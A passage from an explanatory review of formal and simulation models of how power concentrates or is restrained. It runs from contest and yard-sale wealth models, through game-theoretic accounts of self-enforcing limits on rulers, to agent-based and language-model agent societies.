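One person could still get far enough ahead to make building more power worthwhile. If everyone else has no power and the cost stays at 0.3, the lead required is only 0.02 units in a group of 13, but 1.1 units in a society of 1,000 and 2.8 in a society of a million. The theorem therefore shows that a large number of equally powerful players will let their power decay, but not that one of them will end up in charge. That depends on whether someone has a large enough head start. Someone probably does in most real societies, but the theorem does not establish this, because it depends on their history.

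The prize is also the same size however many people compete for it, but in an appendix Papazyan lets it grow with the population. If the prize is y, equality at full power requires y(N − 1)λ/N² > c. In the example, the prize must exceed about 7.6 for 100 people and 75 for 1,000, or roughly 0.075 per person. Equality remains stable at any population size if the prize grows in proportion to the population and stays above this rate.

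If power has a fixed cap and everyone faces the same costs, a prize this large also destabilises dictatorships and fixed-size oligarchies in large societies, because it gives the powerless a reason to start building power. Papazyan cites evidence that income per person does not systematically rise or fall with population, so it would be natural to assume that a prize such as the national income grows in proportion to population. A fixed prize fits a contest for something indivisible, such as the presidency, since a country has only one president whatever its size.

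Patience matters as much as it did in the models of expulsion. If players look far enough ahead, equality at full power becomes the only stable outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson prove this for two players, and Papazyan reports the same for his model in a remark. Reaching the cap takes a limited time, while the advantage of being there lasts, so sufficiently patient players always find it worthwhile. Papazyan says that this reason offers little insight, but the result means that his case for concentration applies only to fairly short-sighted players, which may describe a politician facing the next election better than a dynasty or a church.

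N is the number of independent competitors, not inhabitants. If three organised blocs compete for power in a country of 60 million people, N is 3, and equality between the blocs can be stable. Papazyan leaves coalition formation to future work but suggests that it might counteract concentration. In his model, a dictator's 12 subjects cannot pool their efforts, whereas in the junta with Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan, three weaker officers could together expel the strongest. Even if the blocs are equal, though, people may not be, because a bloc may have its own dictator.

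The last of these assumptions is that only differences in power matter. Papazyan argues that his results hold for other contest functions, as long as there is a limit to how valuable a little more power can be. The ratio formula that Polborn and Polborn use for juntas violates this condition. In its simplest form (α = 1), each player's chance of winning equals their share of all power. If N players each hold x, a little more power raises a player's chance of winning by (N − 1)/(N²x) per unit, which grows without limit as x shrinks.

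With a cost of 0.3, 13 equal agents would therefore let their power decay only until each had 0.24 units, and 1,000 equal agents until each had 0.003. Anyone who got ahead would gain less from extra power than the others, so the gap would close. Equality is then stable at every group size, though at a low level of power. Dictatorship is never stable, because a dictator without armed rivals would let their power decay until they were easy to challenge.

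Neither the ratio formula nor the difference formula is plausible in every conflict, so the choice between them is an empirical question. The ratio formula implies that an unarmed side never beats an armed one, however small the army. The difference formula implies that a lead of one soldier gives the same advantage in a clash of ten against eleven as in a battle between armies of 100,000.

Whichever formula a model uses, the players want only the prize and don't value power for its own sake. So when power does concentrate in these models, the contest is enough to explain it.

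### Concentration by chance

In Papazyan's model, the winner consumes the prize, so a lucky win brings no advantage in the next conflict. Papazyan notes that unequal outcomes would become more likely if winners also gained power. In the yard-sale model, random pairs of agents bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin. Because gains carry over from one bet to the next, luck alone can concentrate wealth.

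Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have 100 coins each and always bet a fifth of the poorer person's wealth:

| Round | Winner and loser | Bet | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | Ann beats Bob | 20 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | Bob beats Cat | 16 | 120 | 96 | 84 |
| 3 | Cat beats Ann | 16.8 | 103.2 | 96 | 100.8 |
| 4 | Ann beats Bob | 19.2 | 122.4 | 76.8 | 100.8 |
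| 5 | Bob beats Cat | 15.4 | 122.4 | 92.2 | 85.4 |
| 6 | Cat beats Ann | 17.1 | 105.3 | 92.2 | 102.5 |

Everyone has won twice and lost twice, but Bob has lost nearly 8 coins because he had more to stake when he lost than when he won. A different order could have favoured him. Each bet is fair, in that neither side gains coins from it on average, but the gaps between players tend to widen over time.

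Börgers and Greengard prove this by tracking the sum of the squares of everyone's shares of the wealth. This sum is 1/3 when three people have equal shares and 1 when one person has everything. If two people bet a share w of the total wealth on a fair coin, the sum rises by 2w² on average. For example, the first bet in the table is 1/15 of the total wealth and raises the sum from 0.333 to 0.342.

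The sum can never exceed 1, so it cannot keep rising by sizeable amounts, and the bets must eventually shrink towards zero. Each bet is a fraction of the poorer person's wealth, and any two people may meet. All the bets can therefore stay tiny only if the poorer member of every pair has almost nothing, which means one person has almost everything.

Whether wealth concentrates depends on whose wealth sets the size of the bet. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) compares the yard-sale rule with one under which the loser pays a fraction of their own wealth. If someone with 1,000 coins meets someone with 100, and the fraction is a fifth, the richer person can win 20 coins or lose 200. Wealth then settles into a stable distribution because the rich lose so much when they lose, although they would have no reason to take such bets.

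According to *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014), Hayes called this alternative the "theft-and-fraud" model because people would have to deceive richer partners into trading. Under the yard-sale rule, neither side has a strategic reason to refuse, so concentration comes from exchanges that both sides would accept.

Wealth can concentrate even when the odds slightly favour the poor. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) identifies a range of odds at which the poorer person gains on average but one person still ends up with everything. If each bet is a fifth of the poorer person's wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so they must win more than 55 per cent of the time to avoid getting poorer in the long run. At 53 per cent, they gain on average, but only because of a few long winning streaks, and almost everyone who stays poor for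 long gets poorer.

When the coin is fair, a flat tax with equal payouts stops one person from taking everything by moving wealth back towards the average. If Ann, Bob and Cat have 300 coins in total and each pays 1 per cent of their own coins after each round, each gets 1 coin back. Someone with 10 coins gains 0.9, while someone with 280 loses 1.8.

When the coin favours the richer person, the redistributive tax has to outweigh that advantage to prevent oligarchy. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) puts the threshold where the redistribution rate equals the parameter for how strongly wealth improves the odds.

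Real wealth is very unequal but far less concentrated than in the untaxed model. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, list wealth Gini coefficients for ten countries in 2000, ranging from 0.55 in China to 0.80 in the United States. Redistribution could account for the difference between the model and real economies, but so could many things the model leaves out. In its basic form, nobody produces, earns or inherits anything, and total wealth never changes. Greenberg and Gao argue that models of this kind need a more explicit economic structure before they can explain much.

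### Wealth without power

In the yard-sale model, the agent who ends up with all the wealth has no power in the sense used here. They cannot force anyone to trade, and they cannot change the odds or abolish the tax. The right to decide does not shift as wealth concentrates, because nobody in the model decides anything.

Wealth gives power only if it can buy something that overcomes resistance, such as soldiers, campaign advertising or a say in the rules. The version with a biased coin partly represents this, because wealth improves the chance of gaining more. In Papazyan's model, power wins resources, but resources do not buy power. Neither model includes the full cycle, in which the rich buy power and use it to get richer.

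The tax in the yard-sale model also comes from outside the model. Nobody has to agree to it or enforce it, and the rich cannot lobby against it. Papazyan notes that real intervention is harder, because whoever tries to stop power from concentrating joins the contest.

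## Models of rules that restrain the powerful

A limit on power works only if someone enforces it, and a ruler who commands the army can ignore a court. Models of self-enforcing limits therefore assume no outside enforcer. In these models, a ruler obeys a limit because breaking it would turn enough people against the ruler at once. Those people must act together, even though each may do better by standing aside.

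Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, point out that models of dictatorship usually give dictators the same desires as elected leaders, such as staying in office and getting rich. The two differ in how far other people can stop them, and the ruler's character plays little part in the explanation.

### One ruler and two groups

The best-known model is in Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). A ruler can rob one or both of two groups, such as landowners and merchants. Each group then decides whether to resist, and the ruler falls only if both resist.

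Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, put numbers on the game. Robbery costs a victim 6 but brings the ruler only 3, because half of the wealth is destroyed. A ruler who robs one group can give the other 1 of the 3 as a bribe. Suppose also that resisting costs a group 1 and that losing power costs the ruler 6. Compared with no robbery, the payoffs are:

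| What happens | Ruler | Landowners | Merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler robs both, nobody resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Ruler robs both, both resist | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| Ruler robs landowners, nobody resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Ruler robs landowners, only they resist | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Ruler robs landowners, both resist | −6 | −1 | −1 |

When the ruler robs both groups, each will resist if it expects the other to. Robbing only the landowners is safer for the ruler. The merchants get 1 by standing by and lose 1 by joining the resistance, so they stand by. The landowners expect this and give in. When the game is played once and each group cares only about its own payoff, there is no equilibrium in which the ruler robs nobody.

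Repetition can change this. Suppose both groups expect to resist any robbery together, and also expect that if either ever stands by, the ruler will rob both of them every year from then on. With a yearly discount factor of δ, the merchants get 1 − 6δ/(1 − δ) by standing by and −1 by resisting. They resist if:

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, so δ ≥ 1/4

The ruler then robs nobody. The merchants are as selfish as before, but they now defend the landowners in order to protect themselves.

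Cason and Mui point out that repetition also helps the ruler, who can rob the landowners for as long as the merchants cooperate and turn on the merchants if they ever resist. If the merchants doubt that the landowners would come to their aid, they expect to gain 1 a year by cooperating and lose 6 a year by resisting, so patience makes them more obedient. The same two groups can therefore end up with a restrained ruler or one who robs the landowners for ever, depending on what each group expects of the other.

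### Agreeing where the line is

The groups can resist together only if they also agree on what counts as robbery. Suppose the landowners think any land tax above 10 per cent is robbery, while the merchants object only above 20 per cent. For customs duties, the merchants' limit is 10 per cent and the landowners' is 20. The ruler can then charge 20 per cent on both, because neither tax provokes both groups. If the groups agreed to resist anything above 10 per cent, each would pay half as much.

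The landowners and merchants may still fail to agree on limits, because the landowners would rather have a low limit on land tax and a loose one on duties, and the merchants the reverse. Weingast describes the policing of rights as a coordination problem with "asymmetries difficult to resolve in a decentralized manner". A constitution or a pact between leaders can help by picking one limit among the many that would work. People must be able to see when the ruler has broken it, but it need not be the fairest one. For example, "no new tax without a vote of parliament" is easier to police than "no unreasonable taxes".

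Some of the ruler's own beneficiaries must also be willing to defend the line. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Weingast gives the example of the American election of 1800, when President John Adams lost because enough supporters of his own Federalist party thought it had abused its powers and voted against him.

A ruler also needs officials to carry out orders. An official who alone refuses to arrest a journalist will probably lose the job, but a ruler can't easily replace a whole police force. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-known human rights laws can coordinate officials' expectations of one another. If each official knows the law and knows that the others know it too, refusing becomes less risky. On this account, publicising a law can restrain a government even if no court can enforce it.

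In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast criticise social scientists who equate law with a stable government that can enforce its own rules. But a limit on the ruler that enough people defend may not protect everyone. If there were three groups and any two could bring down the ruler, two could agree to defend each other and let the ruler rob the third.

### Why a leader might want to be removable

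A ruler may also accept limits to attract supporters. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) starts from a commitment problem. A leader needs captains to win a battle for power and promises to pay them afterwards, but can keep the money once the battle is over.

In Myerson's numerical example, an island gives its ruler an income of 90 a year. A challenger arrives once every five years on average, and everyone discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Fighting a battle costs each captain 5. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability n^1.5/(n^1.5 + m^1.5).

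Suppose both sides have 30 captains, so each side wins half the time. Battle costs a captain 5, so a captain will fight only if a place on the winning side is worth at least 10. That requires a salary of 2.5 a year. The 30 captains cost 75 a year, which leaves the leader 15.

Whether the captains believe the promise depends on what happens to a leader who breaks it:

- If captains never compare notes, the leader can cheat some of them while the rest go on fighting. Myerson calls such a leader *absolute*. In the example, an absolute leader cannot credibly recruit anyone once rivals have more than about 12 captains.
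- If the captains meet at a court, cheating one of them can cost the leader the support of all. But the leader could still keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrived, which is worth 360 today. Paying everyone is worth only 100 (15 a year, with a risk of defeat in each battle). Against a rival with 30 captains, nobody believes this leader either.
- If the court can depose the leader at once, cheating is worth nothing. The leader pays, and the captains fight.

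Competition for power therefore favours leaders whose supporters can remove them. This does not spread power very far, because the leader and 30 captains still control everything on the island. The court protects its members from the leader, but the rest of the population has no such protection from the court.

Myerson also considers captains who rule as equals. Each new member then gets an equal share instead of the lowest acceptable salary, so the group prefers to stay small. In the example, it settles at 18 members. By Myerson's formula, those 18 would win only about 32 per cent of their battles against a leader with 30 captains. Equality can leave a group weaker against a rival with a single leader, though the disadvantage shrinks when challenges are frequent. The contest therefore favours having a single leader who can be removed.

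Gehlbach and colleagues show that not every leader gains from a court, using a version of the model with two supporters and two rounds. Suppose helping costs each supporter 3 per round, and the leader's survival to the end is worth 4 to each supporter and 5 to the leader. Each supporter then needs a payment of 2 after the first round. If the leader cheats one of them, that supporter quits, and the leader must survive the second round with only the other's help.

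If the chance of surviving with one supporter is 50 per cent, the leader pays both even without a court, because paying both leaves 5 − 4 = 1 and cheating one leaves only 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. At 70 per cent, cheating one leaves 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the supporters don't trust the promise and a court would help. At 80 per cent, each supporter would rather help in the second round whatever the leader has done, because an 80 per cent chance of getting 4 is worth more than the cost of 3. The supporters' threat to walk out is then not credible, so a court cannot restrain a leader this strong.

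### Power grabs in small steps

Courts also depend on knowing when the leader has broken the bargain. In a 2009 model by the political scientist Milan Svolik, a leader's allies can rebel, but they see only imperfect signs of whether the leader is taking more power than agreed. Each unpunished power grab makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed.

A simplified example shows how this can end in one-person rule. Suppose sharing power is worth 10 to the allies, a successful rebellion preserves that value, a failed one leaves them with nothing, and letting a grab succeed leaves them with 5. If their chance of winning a rebellion is p and they think a grab is under way with probability s, they rebel when 10p > 10 − 5s. Let each successful grab lower p by ten percentage points:

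| Grabs so far | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | How sure of a new grab the allies must be before they rebel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | More than 40% |
| 1 | 70% | More than 60% |
| 2 | 60% | More than 80% |
| 3 | 50% | No certainty is enough |

After three grabs, the leader can take the rest openly. Leaders are most at risk early on, because the allies will then act on fairly weak suspicion. They sometimes rebel even against a leader who has kept the agreement. Insiders also overthrow rulers in practice. Egorov and Sonin cite Svolik's count that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers ousted between 1945 and 2002.

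Clear rules and regular meetings make small power grabs easier to detect. If a leader limited to two terms stays for a third, everyone learns of the violation on the same day. Gehlbach and colleagues find this mechanism in several models of dictatorship, where parties and legislatures help supporters notice when the leader has cheated one of them.

Even when everyone can see a leader trying to grab power, they may leave it to someone else to resist. Suppose any one of several strong allies could stop the leader. Each ally who acts loses 1, and every ally gains 5 if the leader is stopped. A single strong ally will always act, but two or more can each hope that another will, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all the allies act with the same probability, each is indifferent between acting and waiting, so the chance that none of the others acts must be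 1/5. With N allies, the chance that nobody acts is (1/5)^(N/(N − 1)), which is 4 per cent for two allies, 13 per cent for five and 17 per cent for ten.

Adding powerful allies can make a power grab easier, even if they all want to stop it, because each may wait for another to act. Allies may also hold back because they suspect that others will side with the leader, and an outside observer can't tell the two motives apart. The waiting ends if everyone expects a particular ally to act, which gives a group a reason to make one person responsible for raising the alarm. Waiting is also less of a problem when resistance needs several people, because each knows the effort would fail without them.

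### Limits that backfire

Daniel Diermeier, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in *Political Economy of Redistribution* (2017) that giving more people a veto can leave property less safe. People without a veto may protect one another because each expects to be the next victim, and giving one of them a veto can remove that person from the alliance.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have $4 each, Dan has nothing and Eve has $8. Redistribution needs three of the five votes, and Eve has a veto. Eve would like to take Cat's money and can easily get Dan's vote, but she also needs Ann's or Bob's. If Cat loses her money, she and Dan will both have nothing to lose, and Eve can use their votes to take Ann's and Bob's money too. Ann and Bob foresee this, so they refuse to support taking Cat's money.

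If Ann also gets a veto, she no longer needs Bob and Cat. She and Eve can buy the one other vote they need cheaply from Dan and share most of Bob's and Cat's money.

Raising the required majority can do similar damage. If redistribution needs four votes and only Eve has a veto, any two people can block it. Ann and Bob can now protect each other without Cat, so they can join Eve and Dan in taking Cat's money.

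Diermeier and colleagues assume very patient players and wealth that comes in indivisible units. In Nunnari's game, members can transfer any amount, and a veto player gradually takes almost everything even when members are patient. The protection that members without a veto give one another is therefore fragile.

Formal limits can also fail because the powerful pay to get around them. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson modelled an elite that loses formal power when a country becomes democratic and responds by spending more on other sources of power, such as lobbying, bribery or private militias.

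A small example shows their main point. Suppose the elite's chance of controlling policy is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is its lead in power over the citizens. Control is worth 10 to the elite, and each unit of power costs it 1. The elite buys power until its lead is about 2.1 units, which gives it control 89 per cent of the time. If a new constitution gives the citizens 3 extra units, the elite spends 3 more to restore its lead, and its chance of control remains 89 per cent.

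However, a large enough reform works. Once the citizens gain more than about 6.8 units, offsetting that gain would cost the elite more than control is worth, so it stops spending and its chance of control falls to about 0.1 per cent. Gradual reforms may therefore seem useless until one succeeds completely.

Making actual power more expensive works sooner. If each unit costs the elite 2 instead of 1, its chance of control falls to 72 per cent even without a new constitution, and it gives up once the citizens gain about 2.1 units. In the first case, the elite offsets reform exactly only because every unit costs the same. If each further unit cost more than the last, the elite would make up for only part of any reform.

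### What different designs need in order to work

No constitutional design will last if one side expects to do much better by fighting. *Constitution or Conflict?* (Grossman 2002) finds that a constitution is more likely to be self-enforcing when no party has a big advantage in civil conflict. If war destroys a fifth of what two sides are fighting over, a side with a 60 per cent chance of winning expects to get 48 per cent of the original amount by fighting, so it will accept an equal split. A side with a 90 per cent chance expects 72 per cent, so it will reject an equal split.

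*Rotation in office* works only if leaders can leave safely and would take a serious risk by trying to stay. Suppose another term is worth 10 to a president, retirement is worth 6, and an attempt to stay succeeds half the time and is worth nothing if it fails. The president will retire, because the attempt is worth only 5. If the next government is likely to jail former presidents, retirement may be worth nothing, and the same president will try to stay. Weingast makes this point in another passage that Econlib quotes, saying that where people lack liberty, it is "dangerous to give up power". The president's rivals must also remain strong enough to enforce the end of the term, as in Egorov and Sonin's example of three factions.

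*Choosing officers by lot* removes the reward for building up power to win office. If nobody can rig the draw and the winner cannot cancel the next one, it has the same effect as giving power zero weight (λ = 0) in Papazyan's contest formula.

Rich people can still bribe whoever wins the lottery, and permanent staff can still steer an inexperienced officer. Individual decisions can still be unfair, since a randomly chosen proposer in Baron and Ferejohn's legislature keeps more than half of the money. But unlike a published rota, a lottery held just before each turn prevents anyone from exploiting advance knowledge of who will propose next.

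*Supermajorities* protect people who can form a blocking group, but raising the threshold may change whose support is needed. Cat loses her protection when the required majority rises from three votes to four, and in the junta of Ann, Bob and Cat, Ann was safe under simple majority but not under a 60 per cent rule. Li, Roland and Xie (2022), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, study a council whose members can fight to become king. The winner may then persecute others if the council agrees. Only a unanimity rule guarantees peace. Under any weaker rule, there can be an equilibrium in which every member fights for the throne in every period. But if every decision requires unanimity, anyone who likes the default can block every reform, so the rule suits decisions about expelling or punishing members better than ordinary policy.

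Divided powers restrain a leader only if reuniting them costs too much. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) argues that a constitution binds a strong leader when it deters the leader from both bribing and coercing legislators. Suppose a leader would gain 100 from an illegal measure and needs 51 votes. If each vote costs 1, the leader buys them for 51. If voters punish corrupt legislators so severely that each demands 2, the votes cost 102 and the leader gives up, unless threatening the legislators would cost less than 100.

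## Simulated societies, from simple rules to language models

In an agent-based simulation, many small programs interact repeatedly under fixed rules while a researcher records what happens to the whole population. Researchers can use these programs, like Gode and Sunder's random traders, to test whether a result depends on human motives. But the programmer chooses the rules, and those rules can build in the result.

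### Classes among identical bargainers

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001), Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young had identical agents meet in random pairs to divide a sum of 100. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70. Both get what they demanded if the total is 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Agents remember what their recent opponents demanded and choose whatever would have gained them the most against those demands, apart from an occasional random choice.

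What an agent should demand therefore depends on whom it has met:

| Last ten opponents demanded | Average from demanding 30 | From demanding 50 | From demanding 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 every time | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 nine times, 30 once | 30 | 5 | 7 |
| 30 nine times, 70 once | 30 | 45 | 63 |

A population in which everyone asks for 50 keeps asking for 50. But Axtell, Epstein and Young also gave each agent a visible tag, such as a colour, which had no effect on the payoffs, and let agents remember their encounters with each colour separately. If a run of random demands leads green agents to expect blue agents to demand 70, the greens ask for 30, and the blues learn to expect this and ask for 70 from then on. Neither side can then gain by changing its demand alone. Blues get more than twice as much as greens whenever the two meet, although everyone follows the same rule.

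This divides the population into classes more than it concentrates power, since half the population may be blue. Other runs settle on equal shares for everyone instead. In the very long run, random demands will break up any class division, and if they are rare enough, the population spends most of its time at equal shares. But the time this takes grows so quickly with the length of the agents' memory that inequality can outlast any practical simulation.

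### Why followers might accept a leader

Unlike the bargainers, who never choose whom to deal with, the agents in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) choose whether to have a leader and whether to leave one. Powers and Lehmann wanted to explain how small, fairly equal groups could have become large and despotic without a leader who was already strong enough to force the change.

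The simulated people live in 50 places, each able to support about 20 of them at first. They inherit a few traits from one parent, with occasional mutations. One trait determines whether they accept a leader. Another determines how much of the group's surplus they keep when leading, and a third determines how large a share a leader can take before a follower's children move away. Each generation, a random draw picks a leader in each place from those who accept one. The simulated people don't reason or want anything, and traits spread if their carriers have more surviving children.

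In Powers and Lehmann's model, a group of n people produces a surplus with probability e^(−gn), so larger groups fail more often. They set g at 0.01 for groups with a leader and at a higher value for groups without one. A group of 40 has a 67 per cent chance of producing a surplus with a leader. Without one, the chance is 2 per cent if g is 0.1 and 45 per cent if g is 0.02.

In the first case, followers receive more surplus on average than leaderless people if the leader keeps less than about 97 per cent. In the second, the limit is 33 per cent. In the simulations, the preference for a leader spread through the population when g was 0.1 but did not spread when it was 0.02. Followers who accept inequality can be better off than people who refuse it, but only if leaders are very useful.

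Hierarchy lasted only if the surplus also made groups grow. When the surplus added little to the population, hierarchy appeared but later collapsed. With a leader, groups grew from about 40 people to 80, and a large group crowds out anyone nearby who tries to live without a leader. By Powers and Lehmann's formula, a lone leaderless person has about 1.2 children among 20 followers, so leaderless living can spread again, but only about 0.6 among 80 followers, so it dies out.

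How much the leader takes depends on how dangerous it is to leave. If moving is safe, followers' children desert greedy leaders, and leaders evolve to share most of the surplus. If one in five dies on the way, followers evolve to tolerate greedier leaders, who keep more of the surplus. Followers who can leave don't need a court to solve the commitment problem from Myerson's model.

Even the greediest leaders do not found secure dynasties. Powers and Lehmann point out that a leader with more children is more likely to have one of them chosen as the next leader. But in a group of 80, a leader who keeps half the surplus has roughly three and a half times as many children as a follower, so the chance that one of them becomes the next leader is about 4 per cent if nobody moves away. The leader controls much of what the group produces, but leadership keeps passing to different families.

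In *From disorganized equality to efficient hierarchy* (2020), Cédric Perret and colleagues examined what makes leaders useful. In their simulations, group members must reach agreement before they can act together, and some members influence others more than others influence them. Agreement takes longer in larger groups, but the delay grows more slowly when a few members have most of the influence. Because this saves time, hierarchy can evolve as groups grow, even if leaders take a larger share of the benefits. This mechanism differs from the one in Papazyan's theorem, where large groups become unequal because most people give up competing.

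Saving time does not require a permanent ruler, though. *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019) observes that informal leadership also makes groups easier to organise, so it is puzzling that formal hierarchies with a designated leader are so common when they take more resources to run. In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) found that a model can have no leader, a changing leader or one long-term leader, depending on how unequal the relationships between individuals are. In the middle phase, a leader can fall from the top to the bottom as somebody new takes over. This phase always has a leader but does not meet the definition of concentration used here.

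### Selfish agents who end up equal

Evolution can also favour resistance to the strong. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), Sergey Gavrilets simulated groups in which stronger members take food from weaker ones and so have more offspring. He tested whether a tendency to help the victim could spread, even though helping is risky and the helper's own food hasn't been taken.

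When a bully takes food from another group member, bystanders can lose too. In a simplified version of the model, each member's share of the next generation is proportional to the square of their food, so doubling someone's food quadruples their weight in the total. Ann, Bob and Cat start with 3 units each, and each expects a third of the offspring. If Bob takes 2 units from Cat, the squares are 9, 25 and 1, and Ann's share falls from 33 to 26 per cent even though she still has all her food. In a group of ten, the same theft lowers her share only from 10 to 9.2 per cent. Gavrilets found the effect strongest in small groups for this reason.

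The tendency to help victims spreads only if two allies are also much more effective against a bully than either is alone. When Gavrilets made coalitions effective enough, this tendency spread and inequality within groups fell sharply. The agents did not need to start with any concern for fairness.

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, give their agents only selfish drives. Each wants to dominate the others and resents anyone who dominates it. At first the agents form a hierarchy. As their capacity for language grows, gossip lets those who resent the dominant individual find one another and form coalitions. At a certain point the hierarchy suddenly collapses, and a coalition of the whole population holds the top position.

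These simulations are strong evidence that power can concentrate without human ambition, and that ambition doesn't always lead to concentration. In Powers and Lehmann's model, leaders take most of the surplus when leaving is hard, even though the agents have no ambition. Calmettes and Weiss's agents are very ambitious but end up equal once they can gossip.

### A sovereign among language-model agents

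Since 2023, researchers have also built simulated societies from large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. These agents can bargain, threaten and explain themselves in ordinary language. They are a weaker test of human motives than agents that follow simple rules, because they have learned from that writing how people behave and talk about power, and may be imitating people if they create a king.

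*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would re-enact the theory of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government would fight constantly until they submitted to a sovereign for safety. The experiment used nine agents run by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, ate 1 unit of food a day, and could farm, trade, rob or donate once a day. A robbery victim could fight back or concede. A victim that conceded became the robber's subordinate. The robber could then take what it liked from the victim but was supposed to protect it from others.

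In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single sovereign. This took 21 days in the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39 per cent of all actions before there was a sovereign to 4 per cent afterwards. Farming and trade increased, but no agent ever donated anything.

The rules made this outcome hard to avoid. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates with it. The number of independent groups could therefore fall from nine but never rise, and once eight group leaders had submitted, only one ruler remained. Subordinates could not rebel or leave, whereas in Powers and Lehmann's model the ability to leave restrained leaders. Differences in strength hardly mattered, since an agent one standard deviation stronger than average won only 55 per cent of its fights against an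 average agent.

The instructions pushed in the same direction. They told agents to be self-centred, to value glory above self-preservation, to ignore ethics, and to give in after losing many times to the same opponent. Dai and colleagues varied the numbers for aggressiveness and greed and found little effect, but this does not show that motives were irrelevant, because every agent was still told to seek glory.

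Two changes delayed or prevented the sovereign's rise. When agents remembered only the previous day, they forgot their defeats and kept fighting, so a single ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge and sometimes never did. The other change restricted the model to its most probable responses, and at one such setting the agents did nothing except rob and resist. Even under rules that only allow groups to merge, a single ruler emerged only if agents learned from losing.

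### Busy agents in large teams

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with about 98,000 runs and teams of 8 to 512 agents. The teams worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All agents in a team used the same model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with the same basic instructions. They could propose a claim, revise or contradict another agent's claim, merge several claims, or delegate part of the task.

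Venkatesh and Cui measured how unevenly the agents shared this activity. The last column below converts their results into the number of equally active agents that would give the same degree of concentration:

| Agents in the team | Gini coefficient of activity | Equivalent number of equally active agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 7 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 26 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 93 |
| 512 | 0.39 | 328 |

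Activity became more concentrated as teams grew, but the teams stayed far from oligarchy. In the largest teams, the busiest tenth of agents did 29 per cent of the work, or about 34 per cent according to another figure from Venkatesh and Cui. The Gini coefficient of 0.39 is well below those Greenberg and Gao list for national wealth. Venkatesh and Cui also compare their results with perfectly equal shares, although chance alone would make some agents busier than others.

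They explain the pattern by *preferential attachment*, which means that whatever has already attracted attention attracts more. If claim i has drawn xᵢ responses so far, the chance that an agent picks it to work on next is:

P(claim i) = xᵢᵝ / (x₁ᵝ + x₂ᵝ + …)

At β = 0, earlier responses make no difference. At β = 1, a claim with 16 responses is 16 times as likely to draw the next one as a claim with one response. The overall estimate for GPT-4o-mini was 0.16, which makes the claim with 16 responses only about 1.6 times as likely to draw the next one. This is a weak form of the feedback that drives the yard-sale model, but the top tenth was busier in conditions with a higher β (correlation 0.97).

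The concentration of work depended heavily on the communication network. With GPT-4o-mini, the busiest tenth of agents did 32 per cent of the work when every agent could contact every other, and 17 per cent when the agents formed a chain and could contact only their neighbours. With the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the busiest tenth in a chain did 11 per cent, just above the 10 per cent that an equal split would give. Concentration also fell when Venkatesh and Cui made agents merge competing claims whenever too many had piled up. Success rates rose by 2 to 12 per cent, so the agents did not need a busy minority to get the work done.

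The word "elites" in the title overstates what the experiment can show. The agents shared a goal, so the study does not test what happens when agents want different things. A busy agent could not impose its view or take anything from the others. Each run lasted only 20 steps, and agents carried no memory from one run to the next, so no lasting elite could form.

### Authority in a simulated village

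*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a village of 18 agents with differing interests who deal with each other repeatedly over 30 rounds. The simulations mostly used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no relatives. The agents needed three kinds of goods in different proportions. In each round they formed communities, discussed who should produce what, and could propose work plans for themselves and up to three others. Each agent then decided for itself, since nobody could enforce a plan.

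An agent had more authority the more closely other agents' final decisions matched what it had proposed to them. Authority stayed unequal through all 30 rounds and went to agents that made many proposals. Ji and colleagues could explain about 70 per cent of the variation in authority using the number of proposals and a few other variables, and about 10 per cent using the other variables alone. Eloquence and accumulated wealth had no clear effect of their own.

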